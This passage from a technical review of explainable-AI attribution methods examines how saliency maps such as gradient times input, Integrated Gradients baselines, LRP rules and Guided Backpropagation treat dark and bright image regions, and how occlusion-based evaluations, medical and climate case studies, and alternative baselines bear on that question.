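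Suppose each layer has two units. The first upper unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 30% to the second, and the second upper unit sends 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first upper unit, and another with all of it on the second. One layer down, their relevance is split 70/30 and 40/60. After three layers with these same percentages, it is split 58/42 and 56/44, and the maps for the two classes are nearly the same.

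Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall size or sign of the map, and software usually removes differences in size by normalising the map before display. Ordinary gradients avoid this because they pass through weights of both signs.

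They tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network and on the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they started the backward pass from two sets of random numbers and checked whether the signals came to point in the same direction as they passed back through the network. This happened for nearly all the modified rules, including the common LRP setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but not for DeepLIFT or the basic LRP rule, which matches gradient times input in ReLU networks.

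These failures concern the later layers. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps unchanged when the early layers were randomised. The method does respond to the early layers, but those layers detect edges and textures rather than whole objects.

The table shows which methods have which problem.

| Method | Multiplies by the pixel value at the end | Loses information from later layers |
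|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | No |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP rule | Yes | No |
| Guided Backpropagation; deconvolution | No | Yes |
| LRP-alpha-beta at common settings; Rectified Gradients | Yes | Yes |

A researcher can tell the two causes apart by comparing the trained and randomised networks' backward signals just above the lowest layer, before the pixel values come in. If these signals differ but the final maps are similar, the input factor is responsible. If the signals already agree, the backward rules are responsible. Another check is to change the encoding and adjust the first layer to match. This alters any similarity that comes from the input factor, as in the digit example, but leaves the higher layers unchanged.

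Brocki and Chung's explanation is therefore right for gradient times input and IG but incomplete for Rectified Gradients. Removing the final multiplication made the planted black square visible, but it can't restore information lost in higher layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this distinction, since all the methods it compared that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomisation.

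A map can fail a randomisation test and still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, with networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object, trained and untrained networks may both produce a map of that object because nothing else is there. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets methods like Guided Backpropagation as representing the input information a network used, rather than giving each input a score. If this is right, a strong response at a pixel doesn't measure how much the pixel mattered.

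### Changing the brightness of the picture

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, kept the network fixed and altered 500 ImageNet photographs in small steps. They changed brightness, hue or saturation, and in other runs rotated, scaled or moved the picture. They expected the maps to stay the same under the three colour changes, because slight changes in colour don't change what the object is. For each kind of change, they chose a range wide enough to lower the average probability of the correct class by at least 10% at one end of the range.

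To measure stability, Tětková and Hansen correlated the map of the original picture with the map of each altered version. They took the area under the curve of correlation against size of change, then divided it by the matching area for the class probability. A result of 1 means the map was as stable as the prediction, and a lower result means it was less stable. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained with varied image alterations, on the 391 pictures it classified correctly.

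| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 |
| Gradient times input | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| IG | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 |
| LRP, flat rule at the lowest layer, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ above | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
| LRP, box rule at the lowest layer | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 |

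The first two rows are the most useful for the question of dark regions because their methods differ only in whether they multiply by the pixel value. The two methods were about equally stable under changes of hue and saturation, but gradient times input scored about 30% lower under changes of brightness, as one would expect if the pixel values themselves determined part of the map.

The expected size of this effect depends on the encoding. If the gradients stay the same and are unrelated to the pixel values, and those values are spread evenly over the scale, adding 0.3 to every pixel leaves a correlation of 0.98 between the gradient-times-input maps before and after the shift when black is encoded as 0. The correlation is only 0.69 when middle grey is encoded as 0. In this centred encoding, the shift moves some dark pixels close to zero and some greys away from it, so the pattern of strong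 and weak scores changes more.

The multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient scored only 0.468 without it, and IG, which multiplies by a distance from its baseline, was slightly more stable. Training with more varied pictures made little difference to the maps' stability under brightness changes.

The high stability scores of Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution are also a reason not to treat stability as quality. Sixt and colleagues found that maps from both methods barely depend on the later layers, and a map that depends on little of the network will naturally be stable when the network's response changes. The LRP variant with the flat rule may be stable partly for the same reason, because its convolutional layers use the rule for which Sixt and colleagues proved convergence.

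A map that changes with brightness is evidence against the explanation method only if the network's output and internal processing stayed the same. Tětková and Hansen correct for changes in output by dividing by the probability curve, but that curve is an average over many pictures, and the same probability can come from different evidence. For example, a network might recognise a car with equal confidence by its outline in daylight and by its headlights after dark, in which case the correct maps would differ.

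Even a uniform change in brightness alters some activations inside the network. An edge filter whose weights add up to zero gives the same response as before, but a filter that responds to overall brightness does not. Kindermans and colleagues avoided this problem by cancelling the shift in the first layer, so their constant-shift experiment gives cleaner evidence about the attribution formulas than a brightened photograph does. Without that correction, a researcher would at least have to record the activations in each layer and leave out pictures whose activations changed a lot.

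The same caution applies to Debiased-CAM, a method that Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim introduced in 2022. They were concerned that maps become distorted when a picture is blurred, tinted or shifted between day and night, so they trained networks to produce the map that the unaltered picture would have had. That may be a sensible goal for training, but it doesn't show that the original night-time map misrepresented the original network, which may have used different parts of the scene at night.

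### Covering parts of the picture

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a region is to cover it and see how far the class score drops. Pixel flipping turns this into a test of maps. The researcher ranks the pixels or patches by their scores on the map, removes them from the highest to the lowest, and runs the network after each step. A good map should make the class score fall quickly. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the score after $k$ steps out of $L$, the area over the perturbation curve is

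$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

and is usually averaged over many pictures. A larger area is better.

But a network needs a number at every pixel, so "removing" a patch means painting something else there. Take a picture with a dark patch at 0.05 and a bright patch at 0.95, and a network that uses both equally:

$$f = 2x_{\text{bright}} - 2x_{\text{dark}}$$

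The output is 1.8. Painting the bright patch black lowers it to −0.1, a drop of 1.9. Painting the dark patch black raises it only slightly, to 1.9, because the patch was nearly black already. Judged by this test, the dark patch would seem not to matter, or even to count slightly against the class. The last two columns of the table give the area over the curve for a map that ranks the bright patch first and for one that ranks the dark patch first.

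| Fill | Drop from covering the dark patch | Drop from covering the bright patch | Area, bright first | Area, dark first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| White | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Middle grey | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With black at 0, gradient times input gives the bright patch 1.9 and the dark patch −0.1, which are the drops in the first row. IG with a white baseline gives the drops in the second row. In a linear network, covering a patch with a colour and measuring it against a baseline of that colour are the same calculation, so a black fill necessarily favours a map with a black baseline. Deep networks aren't linear, but painting a dark patch black still changes it little. Tětková and Hansen used a black fill in their pixel-flipping test, so their faithfulness scores probably give too little weight to dark regions.

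Filling each patch with its own average colour doesn't solve this, because a black patch stays black. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared the average with white, black, four other fixed colours and random colours. The average was worst at hiding information from the network, especially when the patches were small and therefore nearly uniform.

The painted picture may also confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the missing content. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran pixel flipping with zeros and with random noise, and attributes the drop in score partly to lost information and partly to unnatural, isolated pixels. Inpainting, which fills the gap to match its surroundings, reduces such artefacts, but the cause of a drop remains unclear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared methods using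 simple inpainting. IG's pixel ranking made the score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small, carefully chosen changes mislead a network. A steep early drop can therefore come from a few pixels that the network is unusually sensitive to.

### How much the ranking depends on the fill

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reports the largest comparison of fills. It tested pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The fills were the average colour of the dataset, content from a random training picture, a colour sampled from the photograph itself, inpainting by a simple algorithm, and realistic inpainting by a diffusion model.

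The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first, where a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible. In one example with the most important patches removed first, IG ranked ahead of LRP and the plain gradient when the gaps were filled with content from training pictures, but behind both when they were filled by diffusion inpainting. Someone who wanted to promote a method could therefore choose a fill that favours it.

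To compare the fills, they covered random patches and measured how much confidence the network kept in its original answer. The choice of fill affected this more than the size or shape of the patches or the choice of network, and diffusion inpainting kept confidence highest. The network still mattered, since patches of average colour easily disrupted one ResNet-50, while another, trained with heavily altered pictures, had apparently learned to ignore them. A fill that looks unnatural to a person may therefore do little harm to a particular network, so its effect has to be measured.

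As a remedy, Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the curve for removing the least important patches first and the curve for removing the most important first. SRG reduced the number of different rankings across 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. A random map would score 0. With simple inpainting, LRP scored 0.35, the plain gradient 0.25, IG with a zero baseline 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Taking absolute values raised gradient times input to 0.19, still below the plain gradient, which was also scored using absolute values. Multiplying by the input did not make the maps more faithful in this comparison.

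SRG still has the problem with dark regions. In the two-patch example, the map that ranks the bright patch first gets an SRG of 0.67 with a black fill and −0.67 with a white one. Both removal orders use the same fill, so subtracting one curve from the other can't correct for it. Blücher and colleagues didn't include a pure black fill or report dark and bright patches separately. Their study shows that the fill can decide which method wins, but it doesn't measure how much any method neglects dark regions. More recently, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the baseline and unrealistic altered pictures among the hidden choices that papers need to report before readers can interpret their maps.

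### A fair covering test

A fair test would start with pairs of regions from the same picture, one dark and one bright. They should have the same area and shape, similar contrast inside, and similar contrast with their surroundings. Otherwise a bright region might produce a larger drop only because it is bigger or has sharper edges.

The researcher would then cover each region separately with several fills and record the drop in the class score. The fills would include both black and white, because each disturbs one kind of region more than the other. In the two-patch example, the drop averaged over both fills is 0.9 for each patch, which correctly shows that the patches matter equally. Middle grey, simple inpainting and diffusion inpainting would show whether the result depends on hard, unnatural patches. Blücher and colleagues warn that the outline of a covered area can reveal what was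 there, so identical rectangles are safer than cut-outs that follow the object.

Realistic inpainting needs its own check because a diffusion model filling a gap in a black cat's side may paint the black fur back. The score will then hardly drop, even if the network relies on the fur. Making several inpainted versions of each region and recording how much the pixels changed would show when this happens. Covering both regions at once would also help, since the score may barely change when only one is covered if the network can recognise the object from either.

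With these drops, one can calculate how far a map favours dark or bright regions. Let $D$ be the drop from covering a region and $A$ the total of the map's absolute scores there. For pairs in which both drops are positive, compare the dark region's share of the scores with its share of the drops:

$$\delta = \frac{A_{\text{dark}}}{A_{\text{dark}} + A_{\text{bright}}} - \frac{D_{\text{dark}}}{D_{\text{dark}} + D_{\text{bright}}}$$

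A negative average means the map neglects dark regions, and a positive average means it favours them. With the drops from the grey fill in the example, $\delta$ is −0.45 for gradient times input with black at 0, 0.45 for gradient times input with white at 0, and 0 for the plain gradient.

Repeating the calculation under another encoding, with the first layer adjusted to match, would show whether the attribution method is the cause. The drops would stay the same, so any change in $\delta$ would come from the map.

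Computer-generated pictures could avoid fills. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced artificial birds from which a researcher can remove a whole part, such as the beak, and still get a complete picture. Rendering the same part in dark and light would match area and shape exactly, but a network trained on cartoon birds may use brightness differently from one trained on photographs.

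## Reports from medical, scientific and everyday images

In many medical and scientific images, brightness is part of the evidence. Melanomas are often dark, and a dense cataract looks bright under a narrow beam because it scatters the light back. An attribution map could mark such a region because the network used it or because the attribution method favours regions of that brightness. How much we can learn about dark regions from an applied study therefore depends on what the researchers checked besides the map.

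### Dark skin lesions and the black baseline

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues trained networks to tell melanoma from moles and benign keratoses, which are harmless growths. They compared standard training with adversarial training, which makes a small change to every training picture, calculated to mislead the network. They call the adversarially trained networks robust.

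For IG, they rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and a dark lesion would score close to zero. They argue this from the formula and show no map with a black baseline. For example, suppose a lesion has the value 0.2 and the surrounding skin 0.7, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and both have the same average gradient. With a black baseline, a skin pixel's score is 3.5 times a lesion pixel's. With a white baseline, the lesion pixel's score is about 2.7 times the skin pixel's.

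Margeloiu and colleagues used two random baselines instead. The uniform baseline gives every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value $x$ is then at an average distance of

$$\frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2}$$

from its baseline, which is 0.5 for black or white and 0.25 for middle grey. In the example, the distances are 0.34 for the lesion and 0.29 for the skin, so they nearly balance. The Gaussian baseline is the picture itself plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Unless the software clips the result to the valid range, the average distance is about 0.8 for every pixel, whatever its brightness. Both baselines therefore remove most of the advantage that a black baseline gives to light skin, at the price of some speckle.

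With both baselines, the maps of the robust networks concentrated more on the lesion than those of the standard networks. The pictures and the type of baseline were the same, so pixel values alone can't explain the difference. But Margeloiu and colleagues judged by eye whether a map marked the lesion rather than the background, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The maps also differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed.

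Some of the failure cases in the same study are maps of robust networks that highlight dark regions or hairs. Margeloiu and colleagues call these regions artefacts, but a network that has learned to associate darkness with melanoma could well be using them. The researchers did not test this by brightening or inverting the pictures, and they call for research into the cause.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the network was responsible, at least for the hairs. They made plain gradient maps of the same picture for networks trained with alterations of different strengths. With weak alterations the map marked mostly hairs, and with stronger ones it shifted to the lesion. The picture stayed the same and the plain gradient isn't multiplied by pixel values, so the shift must have come from the networks.

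Margeloiu and colleagues also covered square patches of the pictures and recorded how much the predicted probability fell. For the standard network, patches near the margins mattered, and they dismissed these maps as uninformative. That seems too quick, because the network may really have relied on the margins, although the fill used to cover the patches could also have disturbed its predictions.

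### Dark nuclei in stained tissue

Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei dark blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise cancer in small patches of such tissue from skin, breast and lung tumours. They made their maps with LRP, using the epsilon rule for the last layer and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for the convolutional layers. The nuclei received high scores, especially their membranes and the small dark bodies inside them, and so did the surrounding cytoplasm.

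To check the maps, a pathologist labelled every clearly identifiable cell in five larger images per tumour type: 1,803 cells for breast, 3,961 for melanoma and 2,722 for lung. The researchers averaged the positive scores in a circle around each cell and measured how well these averages separated cancer cells from the other labelled structures. Random maps gave an AUROC of 0.5, and the real maps were clearly better for all three tumours. The AUROC was lowest for melanoma, because lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, also received small positive scores in two of the five images. Without those two images, it was 0.94.

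The nuclei may have been highlighted because the network used them as evidence, or only because they are dark. Multiplication by the pixel value is unlikely to be the cause. If black is 0, multiplication would reduce the scores of dark nuclei. If the software subtracted the average colour of ImageNet, as is usual for the pretrained network that Hägele and colleagues started from, the white background of a slide would be further from zero than a purple nucleus, so multiplication would favour the background. Edges are a more plausible alternative explanation, because a nucleus contrasts sharply with the pink around it.

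The comparison between labelled cells does not fully rule out this objection. Healthy cells have stained nuclei too, so a map that marked all nuclei alike should fail to separate them from cancer cells. But LRP distributes the class score of a whole patch, and the researchers counted only positive scores. A patch that the network classifies as cancer has more positive relevance to distribute than one it classifies as healthy, so a map that marked every nucleus in a patch equally could still separate cancer cells from healthy cells in other patches.

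Comparing cells within the same patch would be a harder test. Lymphocytes come closest to allowing this, because they have dark nuclei and mix with tumour cells, and the separation was worse for them. Positive scores may have spilled over onto neighbouring nuclei. But Hägele and colleagues point out that lymphocytes often accompany tumours, so a network could learn to treat them as a sign of cancer. The positive scores would then be faithful to the network.

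Their best evidence that the maps reflected what the networks had learned comes from changing how the networks were trained. In one experiment, the label depended only on the cell in the middle of the patch. The network's relevance concentrated in the centre, whereas a network trained on randomly placed crops spread it more evenly. In another, they put a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer patch, in a colour close to those of the stain. The network classified the test patches perfectly, and its maps marked the square, although it was hardly visible in some patches. A map that only followed darkness or strong contrast would be unlikely to pick out such a faint square, so this test complements the one by Clark and colleagues, who used a conspicuous watermark.

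In a third experiment, the researchers left dead tissue out of the training data. The resulting network gave positive relevance to about half of the dead areas they examined and wrongly classified large parts of them as cancer. All three changes affected the maps, but none varied how dark the nuclei were.

### Dark fluid and bright tissue in brain scans

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on brain scans from about 45,000 people. The study used prediction targets tied to known brain regions and left the scans unaltered, unlike studies that add artificial lesions.

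The targets were ten measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the average brightness of the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Raw measurements like these are related to the size and age of the whole brain, so a network could predict them from almost any part of the brain. To reduce this problem, the researchers summarised measurements of other regions as principal components, which capture what those regions have in common. They then predicted each target from these components and kept only the part that the components could not explain.

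To check that the remaining signal was local, they removed the target region from the scans and trained new networks. The share of variance the networks could predict fell from 0.74 to 0 for the brightness of the pallidum and to nearly 0 for most other targets, but only from 0.77 to 0.31 for the volume of the brain stem.

Grad-CAM often missed the target region. LRP produced patterns that spread far beyond it, even when the target was only the brightness of the putamen. LRP tended to highlight the fluid-filled ventricles and the brain stem. SmoothGrad located the targets consistently and was also the best at finding bright spots of damaged white matter, for which the researchers had a separate outline for each person.

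The ventricles are dark in the T1-weighted scans that most of these tasks used, so LRP may be favouring dark pixels here too, but the brain stem is not dark. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the LRP rules favour sharp boundaries between fluid and tissue, that the rules mishandle negative contributions, or that extreme values in voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inflate the scores. They do not name darkness as a cause, and they did not test their suggestions separately.

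Their results make it unlikely that multiplying by voxel values is the main reason LRP performed worse than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad also outperformed the two of their four main LRP variants that used a flat rule at the lowest layer, which ignores voxel values. Gradient times input, which multiplies by the voxel value, performed strongly. The main problem is probably the rules for the higher layers. In those layers, all four variants used either $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ or a rule that keeps only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that maps made with these rules, among others, lose information from the later layers.

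Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to gradient times input because a voxel with zero intensity usually lies outside the brain and makes a poor reference point. However, the reference point in their study may not be black. In a companion manuscript, they subtract 232.55 from every intensity and divide by 414.41, so a black voxel has the value −0.56 and zero corresponds to a dim grey. If the main study used the same constants, gradient times input could give nonzero scores to black voxels but not to voxels of that grey.

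Attribution outside the target region is also not as clearly an error as they suggest. To predict a corrected volume, a network has to compare the target with the rest of the brain, just as the network in the wall example uses the floor to correct for the light. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that regions outside the target could serve as suppressors in this way, but they apply the standard of informativeness, arguing that maps for biomedical use should give priority to regions directly related to the target. Removing the target region shows that the rest of the brain is not enough for a prediction, but a network that sees the whole scan may still use the ventricles.

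The ranking was reversed on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM scored higher than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues conclude that popular methods suit everyday photographs better than brain scans. But for the photographs, they counted a map as correct if it fell on the outline of the object. A network can recognise an object from its background, so the methods that best mark objects are not necessarily the most faithful to the network.

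### Bright reflections in cataract photographs

The problem also arises with bright pixels. In *Prediction of Cataract Severity Using Slit Lamp Images*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish milder from denser cataracts in photographs taken with a smartphone and a small lamp. It classified 81.25% of test pictures correctly when the pupil was its natural size and 74.38% when eye drops had widened it.

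The researchers made IG maps and reviewed them by hand. They found that the map for every correct prediction concentrated on the centre of the lens. Of the 71 errors in the test results, they linked 41 (57.75%) to a focus on bright reflections from the cornea, 25 (35.21%) to light at the edges of the picture and 5 (7.04%) to diffuse maps. They took five pictures of each eye under each condition, so the errors probably come from far fewer than 71 eyes.

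This pattern is consistent with the network mistaking glare for a clouded lens. In 66 of the 71 errors, it classified a milder cataract as dense, as one would expect if extra brightness caused the errors. A method that simply favoured bright pixels should also have marked any similar reflections in correctly classified pictures. But a clouded lens is also bright, so such a method could have marked the lens in some pictures and a reflection in others.

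Chen and colleagues do not report their baseline, which would matter here. They normalised the pictures with the standard ImageNet values, which turn black into about −2.1 and white into about 2.2 in the red channel. A baseline of zeros would therefore be almost equally far from both, whereas a black baseline would favour a white reflection over the dark pupil.

The percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement. The dataset has no pixel labels marking the cataract, and Chen and colleagues do not report hiding from the reviewers which predictions were wrong. They also acknowledge that they overlaid heat maps of typical pictures on other pictures, which caused problems with the marks' positions. The percentages therefore give reason to suspect reflections, but they do not measure how many errors reflections caused.

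### Zeros in climate data

In geoscience, the input is often a map of temperature, wind or humidity, and the zero point can depend on the unit. A place at the freezing point of water has the value 0 in degrees Celsius and 273.15 in kelvin. Gradient times input gives that place a score of zero in Celsius but can give it a large score in kelvin.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested this with a task where a known rule gives the correct attribution. The network had to decide whether circular or square frames covered more pixels in artificial pictures, where frame pixels had the value 1 and all others had the value 0. Compared with an empty picture, every pixel of the shape that covers more pixels counts for the answer, and every pixel of the other shape counts against it. After training on 450,000 pictures,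 the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it had learned something very close to the rule.

The researchers then subtracted 1 from every input and adjusted the first layer to keep the predictions the same, as in the constant-shift experiment. This gave the frames the value 0 and the background −1. For their worked examples, the table gives the maps' approximate correlations with the correct map before the shift and describes the maps after it. Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the upper layers and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the convolutional layers, nearly the same combination as in the tissue study. Deep SHAP estimates each input's contribution relative to the training data.

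| Method | Correlation before the shift | Map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 | Zero inside the frames |
| Composite LRP with a flat rule at the lowest layer | 0.7 | Similar to before |
| Gradient times input; IG with a baseline of zeros | 0.5–0.6 | Zero inside the frames |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Similar to before |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | Similar to before |
| LRP-alpha-beta ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 0.1–0.2 | Zero inside the frames |

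The method with the highest correlation thus gave no score to the frames once their value was 0, although the network's predictions were unchanged. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that assigning zero to zeros had, if anything, helped these methods at first, because the empty background should have received no score. The low correlation of LRP-alpha-beta instead came from giving both shapes the same sign.

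After the shift, most of the affected methods marked the outlines of the frames. One would expect this if a filter at the edge of a frame can pass its relevance only to neighbouring background pixels, because the frame pixels are zero. Multiplying by the input can therefore produce a map that looks like the output of an edge detector. The researchers also trained a new network on the shifted pictures and got very similar maps.

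They then applied the methods to a network that counted atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in simulated weather and was right 62% of the time. The researchers had standardised the inputs, so zero stood for the average wind or moisture. A method that ignores zeros would give no score to a place with average wind, even if the network used the contrast between that place and a stronger wind nearby. The maps disagreed widely, but the researchers couldn't tell which were right because nobody knows the correct attribution for the network's predictions.

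### The checks that were missing

Attribution maps of real images can reveal a pattern worth testing, such as a possible response to glare. To find the source of the pattern, the researcher has to change something. The simplest change is to re-encode the image and adjust the model's first layer to match, which needs no new images, labels or training. Of these five studies, only the one on geoscience did this. The four medical cases also need edits to the images themselves.

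| Case | What the study made unlikely or ruled out | Check still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | That pixel values alone explain the difference between standard and robust networks | Give a highlighted dark patch the colour of normal skin and record the class score |
| Stained tissue | That training has no influence on the maps | Lighten the stain in the nuclei, and compare cancer cells with other cells in the same patch |
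| Brain scans | That multiplication by the voxel value is the main cause of LRP's errors | Alter the ventricles and record the prediction of a network trained on whole scans |
| Cataracts | Little about the cause, because the researchers only inspected maps | Remove the reflection and see whether the grade changes, with a stated baseline and reviewers who don't know which predictions were wrong |
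| Artificial frames and climate data | That a change in the network caused the zeros inside the frames | Repeat the shift on the weather network |

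## Methods designed to remove the dependence on brightness

Margeloiu and colleagues replaced the black baseline with random noise because they expected it to hide dark lesions. Other researchers have proposed more general repairs, and most of these also change the baseline. One pixel is enough to check what such a repair does. Suppose a network computes

$$f = wx + c$$

where $x$ is the pixel's value, with black at 0 and white at 1, $w$ is its weight, and $c$ collects everything else. The network responds to this pixel equally strongly at every brightness. If the size of the pixel's score varies with $x$, the variation therefore comes from the method. IG with a black baseline gives $wx$, which is zero for a black pixel.

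### Dropping the multiplication

The plain gradient is $w$ at every brightness, so it passes this check. Removing the final multiplication from Rectified Gradients also made Brocki and Chung's black squares visible.

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) scored attribution maps on ordinary photographs. They blurred each picture, restored the pixels that a map ranked highest, and recorded how much of the network's original confidence came back. The score was the area under the curve of recovered confidence against the compressed file size of the partly restored picture. On a ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.521, gradient times input 0.315 and randomly ranked pixels 0.445, so gradient times input did worse than chance. On an Inception network, the plain gradient scored 0.480, gradient times input 0.298 and randomly ranked pixels 0.278.

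These results favour dropping the factor, but they provide little evidence about dark regions in particular. Blurring barely changes the inside of an evenly dark object, so the result is nearly the same whether a map ranks those pixels high or low.

The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to a meaningful total, and they measure sensitivity instead of contribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded photographs in from a baseline and found that the output for the correct class rose early and then levelled off. The gradient at the full picture can therefore be small even at important pixels, as Sundararajan and colleagues had argued. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a function of two pixels that outputs 1 when both have the middle value of 127 and drops sharply on all sides. At the peak the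 gradient is zero for both pixels, although changing either one would sharply lower the output. IG can't give both pixels a zero, but it can still give one to either of them, because its scores depend on how the function behaves far from the picture.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Keeping only the accumulated gradients gives $w$ in the linear check and is less vulnerable to the levelling-off, but loses completeness. FullGrad, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, keeps gradient times input and adds maps for the contributions of the network's biases, which can give a black area a score. In practice the total is no longer exact, because the implementation leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers and rescales the maps.

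### Black and white baselines together

XRAI ranks regions instead of pixels. It divides the picture into overlapping segments, adds up the IG scores in each, and picks the segments with the highest total relative to their area. Kapishnikov and colleagues calculate these scores with both a black and a white baseline. In their photograph of a black beetle, IG with only a black baseline left the centre of the beetle blank and marked the bright background. When they used both baselines together, dark and bright pixels received scores.

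They justify the pair by pointing out that a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1:

$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1$$

Averaging IG scores from a black and a white baseline moves the blind spot from black to mid-grey. For a linear model with weight $w$ and pixel brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, the black baseline gives $wx$ and the white one gives $w(x-1)$. Their average is $w(x - 0.5)$, which is zero at mid-grey because the two scores have opposite signs and cancel. The argument that two baselines give every pixel an equal chance of scoring considers only the sizes of the scores. Adding the absolute values instead gives $|w|x + |w|(1-x) = |w|$ at every brightness. XRAI can't simply switch to absolute values, because it uses negative totals to reject regions that count against the class.

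The table compares the baselines for plain IG, without XRAI's regions. The first two columns come from the restoration test, and the third measures how well the maps match the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Baseline for IG | Restoration, ResNet-50 | Restoration, Inception | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
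| Black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Four random images | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.709 |

Black and white baselines together scored better than black alone throughout, but it isn't clear that dark pixels are the reason. Combining two maps also averages out some of the noise in the gradients, which could raise the scores by itself. Two baselines in slightly different shades of near-black would have been a useful control. The only direct support for the claim about dark objects is a single example, a beetle.

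Kapishnikov and colleagues also used the pair of baselines on handwritten digits, with one network trained on correct labels and another on random ones. The map for the correctly trained network highlighted the digit, and the other map looked random. With only a black baseline, the blank background could have made the digit's shape visible in both maps.

### Distant, blurred and random baselines

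Sturmfels and colleagues noticed the same problem in a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts were blank in the attribution map. They point out that any single-colour baseline has this defect and discuss four alternatives.

The most distant baseline replaces each pixel value with whichever end of the scale is further away. This keeps every pixel far from its baseline, and in the linear check the size of the score is always at least half of $|w|$. However, the score is $w(x-1)$ for dark pixels and $wx$ for bright ones, so a dark pixel and a bright pixel with the same weight can appear as evidence on opposite sides, one for the class and one against it. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the original picture and so can't represent its absence.

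A blurred copy of the picture, used as the baseline, is closer to what people mean by missing information. The linear score is then $w$ times the difference between the pixel and the average of its surroundings. This is close to zero inside any evenly coloured area, including a black one, so the blurred baseline favours edges and fine texture. Blur IG, another variant in Wang and colleagues' review, gradually reduces the blur along its path. It has a similar weakness in large flat areas, because a pixel gets a score only while the blur is changing its value.

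With uniform noise, which Margeloiu and colleagues also used, some pixels happen to be close to their random value and get a score near zero, which leaves artefacts on the map. Averaging over many noise images removes the artefacts, but in the linear check the result is again $w(x-0.5)$. The fourth alternative adds Gaussian noise to the picture itself, and SmoothTaylor uses much the same idea.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare baselines without naming a best one. They show maps for only four photographs and warn against choosing a baseline by eye. They also ran removal tests on 1,000 correctly classified pictures. Removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the output fastest when the baseline was uniform noise or drawn from the training images. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, a known problem when the fill matches the baseline. When they covered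 a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps.

### Expected Gradients

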